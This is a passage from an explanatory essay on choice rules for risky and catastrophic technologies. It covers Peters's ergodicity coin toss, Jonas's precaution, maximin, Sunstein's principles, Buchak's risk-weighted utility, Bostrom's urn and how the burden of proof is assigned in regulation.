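Losses can also accumulate without any single disaster. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, the physicist Ole Peters (2019) describes a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The average result is a gain of 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5% per toss.

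Over 100 rounds, a starting stake of $100 grows to an average of about $13,150. The median player ends with about 52 cents, and only 14% finish ahead. About 1 in 60,000 players toss at least 71 heads, and they account for more than half of the average. This happens even though the coin is thin-tailed, because gains and losses multiply from round to round.

Peters calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, and he accuses economists of assuming that it is. In expected utility theory, people maximize the average utility of the possible outcomes. Peters thinks this treats a person as if they could share winnings with copies of themselves in parallel universes. He thinks people should instead maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time.

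*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) answers that expected utility theory makes no assumption about processes over time. The theory ranks uncertain prospects, including choices that a person makes only once, and imagining several outcomes doesn't require several universes. The paper also gives a counterexample to maximizing growth, in which a person with $10,000 chooses between two processes that each last three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves them with almost nothing. The second multiplies it by 10 each round, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of dividing it by $10^{200{,}000}$ instead, so they have a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. The first process has the higher average growth rate, but almost everyone would prefer the second. Logarithmic utility also ranks the first process higher,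 so the example is equally awkward for economists who use it.

Peters agrees that the mathematics overlaps. Peters and Adamou (2018) show in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, someone who maximizes long-run growth chooses as if they had logarithmic utility. Ford and Kay (2023) argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that this makes Peters's programme an old investment rule with a new justification. Peters and ten co-authors responded in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* that Ford and Kay had misunderstood how the theory handles uncertainty.

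The theories may predict different behaviour. A group in Copenhagen gave participants about $150 and had them make 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums, then did the same with gambles for fixed percentages of their wealth. Participants were more cautious with percentages, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues point out that the experimenters paid out on only ten randomly chosen rounds, and that percentages are harder to work with, which could itself make people cautious. Toda (2023) argues in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* that the theory has produced few testable implications.

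A person can turn down the bet without settling this dispute. Under the utility function used for the halving gamble, someone with a γ of 0.5 is almost exactly indifferent to the bet, and anyone with a higher γ should refuse it. The usual estimates of γ are well above 0.5, at 1 to 1.5. The answer is the same for one round as for a hundred. Gelman takes the economists' side in *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), observing that people simply don't like uncertainty.

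The same coin is a good bet at a smaller stake. A player who risks a quarter of her wealth each round gains 12.5% or loses 10%, and her wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round. Sharing can also help players who stake all their wealth. If thousands of them toss separate coins and divide the total equally after every round, each player's wealth grows by nearly 5% a round. Sharing doesn't help when a single coin decides the result for everyone, and the whole group then typically loses about 5% a round.

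## Choice rules for catastrophic possibilities

The main theories of choice give the same answer for Peters's coin toss, but the choice of rule can change the decision about a technology that might cause a catastrophe. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed rules that give the worst outcomes more weight than expected value does. Most of these rules have conditions, which people tend to leave out when they quote them.

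### Giving priority to the bad forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), the German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts of a technology's effects disagree, people should give priority to the bad one. According to Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, many scholars credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although he never used the term.

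Jonas's main reason is that modern technology affects the future further ahead than anyone can predict, while the stakes may include the whole of humanity. He also thought that technological processes can gather momentum and escape the control of the people who started them. He worried more about gradual disasters of this kind than about nuclear war, because people fear nuclear war without prompting but have to make an effort to fear for generations they will never meet. He called this deliberate use of fear a "heuristics of fear", and thought it would help people find out what they value, since they recognise what they don't want sooner than what they do.

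Jonas's rule rests on the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. Dinneen notes that Jonas introduced this axiom without proof. Jonas later tried to ground it in the purposes he found in living nature, but Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, objects that this requires a rational metaphysics, which Jonas never really showed to be possible. Many people would accept the axiom anyway, but it gives little reason to follow the rule to someone who doubts that humanity must continue.

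Jonas did allow people to stake everything to avert the greatest evil, though not to gain the greatest good. A statesman may risk the whole nation in a war it must win to survive, but not to make a tolerable life better. Jonas reasoned that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He thought that the great technological ventures mostly aim at improvement rather than rescue, so this permission doesn't cover them. If humanity faces ruin whatever it does, the permission is hard to reconcile with the axiom, because any remedy that might fail is also a gamble with humanity's existence.

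Jonas, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, says it would be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, since warnings are meant to prevent what they predict. This is fair when people acted on the warning. But if failed warnings never count against the people who gave them, nobody can tell good forecasters from bad ones.

### How much of Jonas's rule follows from expected value

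Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, an early workshop draft, treats Jonas's rule as advice about betting. People who think a disaster unlikely can still have good reason to avoid the risk, as the break-even formula shows. The same is true when experts disagree about how likely it is. In an example adapted from Rendall, a homeowner can insure a $500,000 house against fire for $200 a year. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, which makes the insurance worth $50. Another puts it at 1 in 1,000, which makes it worth $500. If the homeowner gives the first adviser a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%, the insurance is worth

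$$0.6\times 50+0.4\times 500=\$230,$$

so the homeowner should buy it, although the more credible adviser's figure implies that it is a waste of money.

Expected value therefore already gives a frightening forecast more influence than its credibility alone would, but not automatic priority. If the insurance cost $300, the homeowner should go without it. Jonas's rule adds automatic priority to ordinary expected-value reasoning, so no price would change the decision.

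Rendall defends the fixed priority as a rule of thumb. He thinks that calculating each case would be impractical, and that people who are allowed to calculate may come to take gambles with humanity's survival lightly, so it would be safer to rule out such gambles altogether. This is a reasonable defence if officials tend to underestimate catastrophic risks. But like any strict ban on risks of ruin, the rule will sometimes reject a technology that would make humanity safer overall.

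### Maximin and the conditions for using it

Maximin is stricter than Jonas's rule because it applies to every choice, not only to those that threaten humanity. The political philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. Rawls didn't think maximin was a sensible rule for most decisions. He thought it suited situations with three features:

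1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
2. The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these features into a rule for environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that precaution is reasonable when all three hold and the outcomes under consideration are realistic, not merely imaginable.

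The condition about gains matters more than it appears to. Suppose people have a secure 100 units of well-being, and a new technology would raise this to 101 if it went well and lower it to −9,900 if it went badly. The gain is 1 and the loss is 10,000, so the break-even probability of disaster is about 0.01%. Maximin and expected value then disagree only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 10,000, and by the first condition nobody can show that it is. In such cases Gardiner's principle leads to nearly the same choices as the break-even argument, without requiring anyone to quantify the disaster.

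### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He described someone in New York with a tedious, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago, but would have to take a flight that has a tiny chance of crashing. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are death if the person accepts and a dull job if they refuse, so it requires them to refuse however good the new job is and however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi added that someone who followed maximin could never cross a street.

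Gardiner's principle allows the New Yorker to take the flight. The example fails the first condition because the chance of a plane crash is well known, and the second because the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job.

It is less clear that the conditions answer the general objection. To exclude remote outcomes as unrealistic, someone has to judge them too improbable to matter, but the principle is for people who can't estimate probabilities. Gardiner's defenders can reply that judging an outcome realistic differs in kind from estimating its probability. An engineer may know a plausible way for a dam to fail, and so take the failure seriously, without being able to say whether its probability is 1% or 0.01%. That is true, but an outcome just on the realistic side of the line can still decide the whole choice, while one just beyond it counts for nothing.

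The conditions also limit where the principle applies. People would probably care about the gains from a technology that might cure common cancers, so the second condition fails and the principle does not apply, even if the technology is very dangerous. And if doing nothing may be as catastrophic as acting, there is no acceptable minimum to protect. Nick Bostrom has this situation in mind when he compares developing advanced AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Gardiner avoids Harsanyi's objection mostly by excluding the cases in which maximin would be absurd. This leaves a defensible rule for technologies with modest benefits and credible, very large harms.

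### Weak precaution, strong precaution and Sunstein's two principles

Legal versions of the precautionary principle vary widely in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, is weak. It only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, is strong. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Versions also differ in whether they permit precaution or demand it. In a European Commission summary that Monika Bobbert quotes, the principle "allows or requires" protective measures before harm occurs.

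Sunstein considers weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible and strong ones unworkable. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and later work, he proposed two narrower principles to replace the strong versions.

His principle for irreversible harm turns option value into a legal rule. Regulators should be willing to pay to keep their options open, but no more than that flexibility is worth, and they must also count the irreversible losses that delay would cause.

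Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm is that regulators should give special attention to the worst outcomes even when they can't estimate the probabilities reliably. The mildest form only corrects the common mistake of treating an unlikely disaster as if it couldn't happen. He also argued that a catastrophe can do more damage than the death toll suggests, since it may cause panic, economic collapse and the failure of institutions. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, like buying insurance that costs more than its expected payout. He would go as far as maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst case, only under severe uncertainty, and only if eliminating the worst case doesn't cost too much or create serious dangers of its own.

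Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The expected saving is $0.8 billion, so on a simple calculation the measure isn't worth its cost. But if the disaster would also trigger a collapse that added 50% to the damage, the expected saving would be $1.2 billion and regulators should adopt the measure. If the measure cost $5 billion, the added damage would have to be much larger to justify it.

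Both principles therefore stay inside cost-benefit reasoning. An analyst who applies them adds costs that might have been left out, or puts a price on risk, and then compares the total with the cost of the precaution. This makes them easier to defend than maximin. But someone has to choose the size of the margin, and an official who wants to approve a technology can choose a small one.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

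Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong principle is that it gives no guidance. The principle forbids anything that carries a possible risk of serious harm, but regulating and doing nothing carry such risks too, so it forbids every option.

His most detailed example is arsenic in American drinking water. Regulators were considering a cut in the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would lead to more than 100 deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. The spending could also cause deaths by making people poorer, since richer people tend to be healthier, and this complicates the case for precaution. Some researchers have estimated how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death in this way.

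| Spending that leads to one extra death | Extra deaths a year from $200 million |
|---|---|
| $7 million | about 29 |
| $15 million | about 13 |
| $50 million | 4 |

On the middle estimate, a rule that saved six lives would lead to thirteen deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would drive some households to highly contaminated private wells. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and accepts that researchers dispute the link between income and mortality. He needs to show only that the rule might cause harm, because the strong principle applies to any possible risk.

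Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity* (2014) extends the objection to global disasters. It lists many, including asteroids, pandemics, wars and volcanic eruptions, and argues that resources are too limited to prevent them all regardless of cost. It also argues that precautions can backfire. For example, warmer, wetter air melts the edges of the polar ice sheets but brings more snow to their centres, so cutting emissions might conceivably make the sea rise faster.

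The sea-level example also shows how a defender of precaution can reply. Satellite measurements since the early 1990s show that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets are both losing ice overall, so melting and the flow of ice into the sea outweigh the extra snow. The two stories about the sea were never equally good reasons for action. Rendall argues that almost any action could in principle lead to catastrophe, but that in most cases there is no more reason to fear acting than abstaining. He would reserve Jonas's rule for the few dangers, such as climate change and nuclear war, that have a well-understood cause and good evidence about which option is riskier.

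This reply works as long as the list stays short. Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats, and his concern for the essence of humanity could extend to much of biotechnology. If the list includes both nuclear reactors and climate change, the rule can require a country both to close its reactors and to keep them open. Rendall accepts that the rule must apply to only a few risks if its followers are to avoid "paralysis and paranoia".

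The philosopher Daniel Steel offered another reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that people should apply the same version of the principle, with the same standard of evidence, to both a precaution and the activity it would restrict. If that version would rule out every option, they need a different one. In the arsenic case, they might demand better evidence than a disputed link between income and mortality, and hold the claim that low levels of arsenic kill to the same standard. The principle might then recommend an option, though perhaps not the strictest limit.

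Sunstein considers a more political defence of the principle, that it corrects officials' tendency to neglect environmental and long-term dangers. He agrees that it sometimes does some good in this way. But when both options carry environmental dangers, as with nuclear power and coal, a general bias towards protecting the environment doesn't favour either.

Sunstein's objection succeeds against a literal reading of the strong principle. It is much weaker against Gardiner's version, which applies only to realistic threats and small gains, and it doesn't apply to Sunstein's own two principles, which already compare the risks on each side. The objection also doesn't support presuming that a technology is beneficial, because if both using and not using it carry risks, people need to assess both.

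### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Maximin looks only at the worst outcome, and expected utility gives it no special importance. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that covers the ground between them in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). A chooser starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes, the value of a gamble is

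$$w+r(q)\,(b-w),$$

where $w$ is the utility of the worse outcome, $b$ is the utility of the better one, $q$ is the probability of the better one, and $r$ is a function that describes the chooser's attitude to risk. If $r(q)=q$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(q)=0$ whenever $q$ is less than 1, it is maximin. A cautious chooser has a function in between, such as $r(q)=q^2$.

Suppose life without a technology is worth 85 units of utility for certain. With it, there is a 90% chance of 100 units and a 10% chance of 0. The expected utility of using the technology is 90, so someone who maximizes expected utility should use it. The cautious chooser values it at

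$$0+0.9^2\times 100=81$$

and should refuse. This isn't diminishing marginal utility, which the units already include. The cautious chooser cares about how the good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities, as well as how good each of them is.

The function $r(q)=q^2$ at most doubles the weight of a bad outcome, and it comes close to doing so when that outcome is very unlikely. If the possible loss equals the gain, the function lowers the break-even probability of loss from 50% to 29%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.5%. Estimates of a technology's risks can differ by far more than a factor of two.

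Buchak's theory also makes a decision depend on how people group their choices. Suppose each of 100 independent projects has an even chance of gaining 3 units or losing 2. The cautious chooser values one project at −2 + 0.25 × 5 = −0.75 and refuses it. But all 100 together gain 50 units on average and have a risk-weighted value of about 36, so the same chooser should accept the programme. People could avoid this conflict by always evaluating the whole programme at once, but a regulator usually sees one application at a time and may reject each project in a set it would have approved together. If a common cause makes all the projects succeed or fail together, grouping them doesn't help, and the programme's risk-weighted value is −75.

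### When risk aversion favours extinction

In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), Richard Pettigrew drops the assumption made so far that extinction is the worst possible outcome. If humanity survives, its future might be long and happy, but it might also be long and full of suffering, which could be worse than extinction. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes then has a reason to prefer extinction.

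Give extinction a utility of 0, a happy future 100 and a miserable future −100. If survival has a 70% chance of leading to the happy future, its expected utility is 70 − 30 = 40, and survival is clearly better than extinction. With $r(q)=q^2$, its value is

$$-100+0.7^2\times 200=-2,$$

and extinction is slightly better. A happy future is more than twice as likely as a miserable one, and risk aversion still reverses the ranking. If the miserable future were nine times as bad as the happy one is good, a 5.2% chance of it would be enough, although expected utility would also favour extinction once that chance passed 10%.

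Pettigrew's result is a problem for anyone who assumes that caution always favours survival. The problem is worse under maximin, because any chance of the miserable future, however small, makes extinction the better option. One could respond by rejecting risk-weighted utility for decisions about humanity as a whole. One could also deny that a miserable future is as likely as 30%, or that the happiness and suffering of different people combine in this way. Jonas avoids the problem because he treats humanity's survival as an axiom instead of deriving it from a dislike of risk. But his axiom also protects the essence of humanity, so he would face a different problem if survival put that essence at risk.

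### One technology under each rule

Imagine a soil microbe that supplies crops with nitrogen, so that farmers no longer need fertiliser. If it works, it brings a gain of 10 units of utility. The best estimate of the chance that it goes wrong is 0.6%. The table applies each rule to three versions of the case:

- **Permanent loss:** If the microbe goes wrong, it spreads and ruins most of the world's farmland for good, a loss of 990 units. The break-even probability is 1%.
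- **Repairable loss:** If it goes wrong, farmers can remove it, and the loss is 20 units.
- **Danger either way:** The microbe could cause the same permanent loss of 990 units, but going without it carries a 2% chance of a global famine that is just as bad and that the microbe would prevent.

| Rule | Permanent loss | Repairable loss | Danger either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Use it (+4) | Use it (+9.8) | Use it (+4 against −19.8) |
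| Jonas | Reject it | Rule doesn't apply | May use it, to avert the greater evil |
| Maximin | Reject it | Reject it | No guidance, since the worst outcomes are equal |
| Gardiner | Reject it, if the 0.6% is unreliable and people care little about the gain | Rule doesn't apply | Rule doesn't apply |
| Strong precaution | Reject it | Reject it | Forbids both options |
| Sunstein, irreversible harm | Wait, if a study could reveal enough | Use it | Compare the value of waiting with the risk of famine |
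| Sunstein, catastrophic harm | Reject it, if the margin of safety is above 67% | Use it | Use it |
| Buchak, with $r(q)=q^2$ | Reject it (−2) | Use it (+9.6) | Use it (−2 against −39.2) |

When the loss is repairable, only the two rules without limiting conditions, maximin and the strong precautionary principle, favour going without the microbe. When both options are dangerous, no rule favours going without it, though two of the rules give no recommendation at all.

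The rules disagree most about the permanent loss, and much of that disagreement depends on the 0.6% chance of disaster. If the chance were 2%, the microbe's expected value would be −10 and no rule in the table would favour using it at once. If it were 0.05%, the expected value would be +9.5 and Buchak's cautious chooser would also accept the microbe. The expected-value rule and Buchak's rule give different answers only when the chance is between 0.5% and 1%, so a better estimate of the probability would often do more to resolve the disagreement between their supporters than further argument about attitudes to risk.

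## What past technologies show, and who carries the burden of proof

To better estimate a new technology's risk, people usually start with how earlier technologies turned out. On the whole, they turned out very well. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five, and today fewer than one in twenty-five do. Average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, and average income is more than ten times what it was two centuries ago. Technology wasn't the only cause, but these gains would have been impossible without vaccines, sewers, fertiliser and engines. Someone in 1800 who presumed that each new technology would do more good than harm would have been right far more often than wrong.

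### The case for trusting the record

In an essay against the precautionary principle, the Hoover Institution argues that most technologies bring net benefits even when they introduce new risks, and gives blood transfusions and air bags as examples. The Hudson Institute imagines American officials assessing the car in 1890 and correctly forecasting that it would one day kill more than 50,000 people a year. They would surely have refused to approve it. Yet Americans later accepted those deaths rather than drive at 20 miles an hour. This is a good reason not to judge a technology by its harms alone, but it also means that a technology can kill tens of thousands of people a year and still count as a success.

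The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), gave a reason to expect a good record. He argued that people discover safety by trying things, making mistakes and adjusting. Under the alternative, which he called "trial without error", nobody may try anything until they know it will be safe. Since nobody can know that in advance, the rule would forbid everything. Even a milder version, which only makes trials more expensive, would leave people living longer with the dangers they already have. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* repeats his example of jogging, which carries risks but tends to make people healthier.

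Wildavsky therefore preferred resilience, the ability to recover from mistakes and learn from them, to predicting and avoiding dangers. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his book, describes a free society in which very large numbers of people make "small forays into the world". Some of them fail, and everyone else learns from it. This works if the forays are small and separate, but much less well if one foray can harm everyone. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

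He also applied the argument to nuclear power. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, he denied that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. Three Mile Island fits his theory fairly well, because little radiation escaped and the industry improved its training afterwards. The industry might have learned the same lesson from a much larger release, but nobody would accept that much harm in order to learn it.

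Thierer uses the same reasoning to defend his permissive default. His main evidence is the internet, where people launched search engines, online shops and social networks without asking permission. He also quotes Thomas Edison, who said that each of his 10,000 failed light bulbs had taught him what wouldn't work, but each of those failures destroyed only a light bulb.

Thierer's exception for irreversible catastrophes applies only if the threat is also "tangible" and "immediate", according to his 2022 blog post *The Precautionary Principle*. Those two conditions exclude many threats. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced poisonous and flammable refrigerants around 1930, and for more than forty years nobody knew that they could destroy the ozone layer. Because the threat was neither tangible nor immediate, Thierer's test would have allowed them. Almost any other test would have done the same,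 though, and governments eventually phased them out.

### What delay costs

The best-documented estimate of the harm from delay comes from American drug approval. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the economic gain from getting drugs to patients sooner was equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. The harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was, by their estimate, at most about 56,000 life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the fees and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

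On these numbers, speed gained at least three times as many life-years as it lost. However, the upper bound on the losses may be less generous than it looks. Critics argue that the estimate used data that understate the harm from drugs like Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 after researchers found that it caused heart attacks.

Even if the estimate is right, it supports faster review more than it supports a presumption of benefit. The fees shortened the time officials spent reading the evidence, but companies still had to run trials and show that their drugs were safe and effective, so the burden of proof stayed with them.

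Other figures for the harm done by precaution are less reliable. An opinion column in Communications of the ACM attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug. Totals like this depend on guesses about how many patients would have taken the drug and how many it would have saved. The Hoover Institution says fears about cancer led Peru to stop chlorinating much of its drinking water, which helped spread a cholera epidemic that killed at least 11,000 people in Latin America. But by its own account, Peruvian officials faced a budget crisis and used the cancer risk as a justification, so their real motive may have been to save money.

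### How much a clean record proves

Suppose people have run $n$ comparable trials without a catastrophe, and each trial had the same independent probability $p$ of causing one. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

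The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. To show that a technology is worth having, a defender needs the bound to fall below the break-even probability.

| Size of the loss | Break-even probability | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $L=G$ | 50% | 5 |
| $L=9G$ | 10% | 29 |
| $L=99G$ | 1% | 299 |
| $L=999G$ | 0.1% | 2,995 |

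If the loss is 999 times the gain, a defender therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials.

A defender could rightly object that expected value depends on the average estimate of the risk, whereas a 95% bound is deliberately pessimistic. If someone starts out thinking that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, their average estimate after $n$ clean trials is $1/(n+2)$, which falls to 0.1% after about 1,000 trials. Someone who starts out fairly sure that the risk is around 1 in 10,000 needs no trials to get below 0.1%, but they have to justify that starting belief some other way.

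It is also doubtful that past technologies are comparable trials. The United States has granted more than 12 million patents, but many are for inventions, such as a better corkscrew, that could not have wrecked a civilisation. Only technologies that could have caused a catastrophe are evidence about its probability. If there have been 20 of them and none caused a disaster, the upper bound on the risk is 14%.

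No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If each year counts as a trial, about eighty years without nuclear use put the upper bound on the risk at 3.7% a year. At that rate, a nuclear war within the next century would be about 98% likely. Few people think the risk is that high, but the record alone is too short to rule it out.

Also, not all past technologies went ahead under a permissive rule. From 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies, nearly all of them in other countries. America's good record with medicines is partly due to officials who didn't presume that new drugs were beneficial, so it would be odd to cite that record as a reason to make that presumption.

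The calculation applies to technologies when nobody knows roughly how they could hurt people or how severe the harm could be, and a good record is the main evidence of safety. A bicycle maker does not need 3,000 clean trials, because everyone knows roughly how a bicycle can hurt people, and none of those ways could end civilisation.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, because people rarely know a ball's colour before they draw it.

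His main example is the atomic bomb. It needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only states have managed it. But suppose physicists had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, and other people would have destroyed more. Before scientists worked out the physics, nobody could have known that bombs would be hard to build.

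Bostrom's hypothesis, which he doesn't claim to have proved, is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at stopping dangerous individuals and at cooperating with each other.

Nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls, and a long run of safe draws is only weak evidence that it doesn't. If one ball in 1,000 were black, there would still be an 82% chance of drawing 200 in a row without finding a black one. Such a run is therefore nearly as likely from that urn as from one with no black balls.

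A better objection is that the balls don't have fixed colours, because whether a technology destroys a society depends on what else the society has. An engineered virus, for example, is less dangerous to people who can make a vaccine in weeks. Progress produces defences as well as threats, but a defence helps only if it arrives in time.

People can also sometimes assess a technology's dangers in advance. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it couldn't. In 1954, however, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion.

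Many readers worry more about Bostrom's remedies than about the risk they address. Stopping every dangerous individual might require constant surveillance of everyone, and a government with that power could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, which is a strong objection to adopting his remedies now but doesn't make the invention of a catastrophic technology any less likely.

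### Records that only survivors can keep

Every historian of technology belongs to a civilisation that has survived so far. If 1,000 civilisations each develop ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 20% chance of causing extinction, about 107 of the civilisations will survive. If the chance is only 0.1%, about 990 will survive. In both cases, the surviving historians will find a record of ten dangerous technologies and no extinctions.

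A record without extinctions may still be evidence about the risk of extinction, even though nobody would be alive to observe any other record. The philosopher John Leslie tells a story in which fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed anything else, since he would have been dead, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, survival is about nine times as likely in the safer of the two cases above, so someone who counts their own survival as evidence should shift their opinion towards that case. Philosophers disagree about when people may count it.

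The filter also hides only total failures, since an accident that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of witnesses. If technologies often came close to ending civilisation, historians should know of several accidents on that scale, but they know of none. This absence is decent evidence against a high risk from technologies whose accidents come in all sizes. It is much weaker evidence about something that either dies out at once or spreads everywhere, because such a technology may never produce a medium-sized accident as a warning.

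### A choice between two errors

The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so officials who assign the burden are choosing which error to risk more, approving something harmful or blocking something good. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but without it, reducing one usually increases the other.

Researchers make the same choice when they design a study. Van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani (2025), in *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*, explain that scientists typically accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't real and a 20% chance of missing one that is. These thresholds make sense for keeping false discoveries out of textbooks, but they may not suit a regulator, because people can be poisoned when a real effect is missed.

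Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 new chemicals, 100 of them harmful, and blocks any that the test flags. The table compares a test with the usual error rates to one with those rates swapped, which raises more false alarms but misses fewer harmful chemicals. Blocking a harmless chemical counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Test | Harmful chemicals approved | Harmless chemicals blocked | Total cost if each harmful approval costs 5 | Total cost if it costs 50 |
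|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 20 | 45 | 145 | 1,045 |
| Reversed rates | 5 | 180 | 205 | 430 |

The reversed test is better once the loss from approving a harmful chemical is more than 9 times the loss from blocking a good one. If only 10 of the 1,000 chemicals were harmful, it would have to be more than 99 times as large. So a good record for a class of products is a reason to put the burden of proof on their critics, but a large enough possible loss can outweigh it.

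The burden of proof for medicines is nearly the opposite of that for ordinary software. An American drug company has to show through trials that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Most software developers can release a program whenever they like, and anyone it harms has to complain or sue afterwards. This difference is mostly sensible, because nobody can recall a drug from a patient's body, while a developer can usually repair a faulty program within days. But the reasoning fails when millions of machines depend on the same program. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, even though the company withdrew it within hours.

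The burden of proof sometimes depends more on habit than on risk. The Hoover Institution compares two ways of producing new crops. Since the 1950s, plant breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or toxic chemicals and kept any useful mutants, without knowing what else had changed. They have sold about 1,400 such varieties with no formal review beforehand. Authorities later had to ban several, including two kinds of squash and a potato, because they contained dangerous levels of toxins. Yet crops made by inserting one or two known genes face long and expensive testing. A difference in risk might still justify the extra testing, for instance if the inserted gene came from a distant species, but officials would have to make that case for the particular crop and not for the technique.

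Regulators also have a career incentive to be cautious. In 1976 the FDA approved a swine flu vaccine that temporarily paralysed a small number of patients, and the public and Congress were furious. Someone who dies waiting for a drug rarely causes a scandal, because neither the family nor the press knows that the drug would have helped. The Hoover Institution quotes a former head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, who couldn't find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug. It acknowledges exceptions, such as the AIDS campaigners who publicised the FDA's delays. Still, the incentive suggests that drug regulators will tend to block too much.

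### How regulators judge evidence of harm

Van Zwanenberg and his co-authors found a bias in the opposite direction. They examined how American and European authorities had assessed four products: a group of fungicides, a genetically modified maize, the sweetener aspartame and the weedkiller glyphosate. They asked whether officials had been equally critical of studies that found harm and studies that didn't.

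British advisers reviewed the fungicides in the late 1980s. Of the 17 long-term animal feeding studies available, seven had found more tumours. The advisers left out all seven without explanation, along with three of the reassuring studies, and accepted the other seven reassuring ones without comment. One of those used only ten rats per group, so six of the ten would have needed tumours for the difference from the control group to be statistically significant. The advisers also dismissed liver tumours in mice that had eaten a breakdown product of the fungicides, saying such tumours are common in mice. In one strain, the tumours appeared in 88% of treated males and 100% of treated females, compared with 21% of untreated males and no untreated females.

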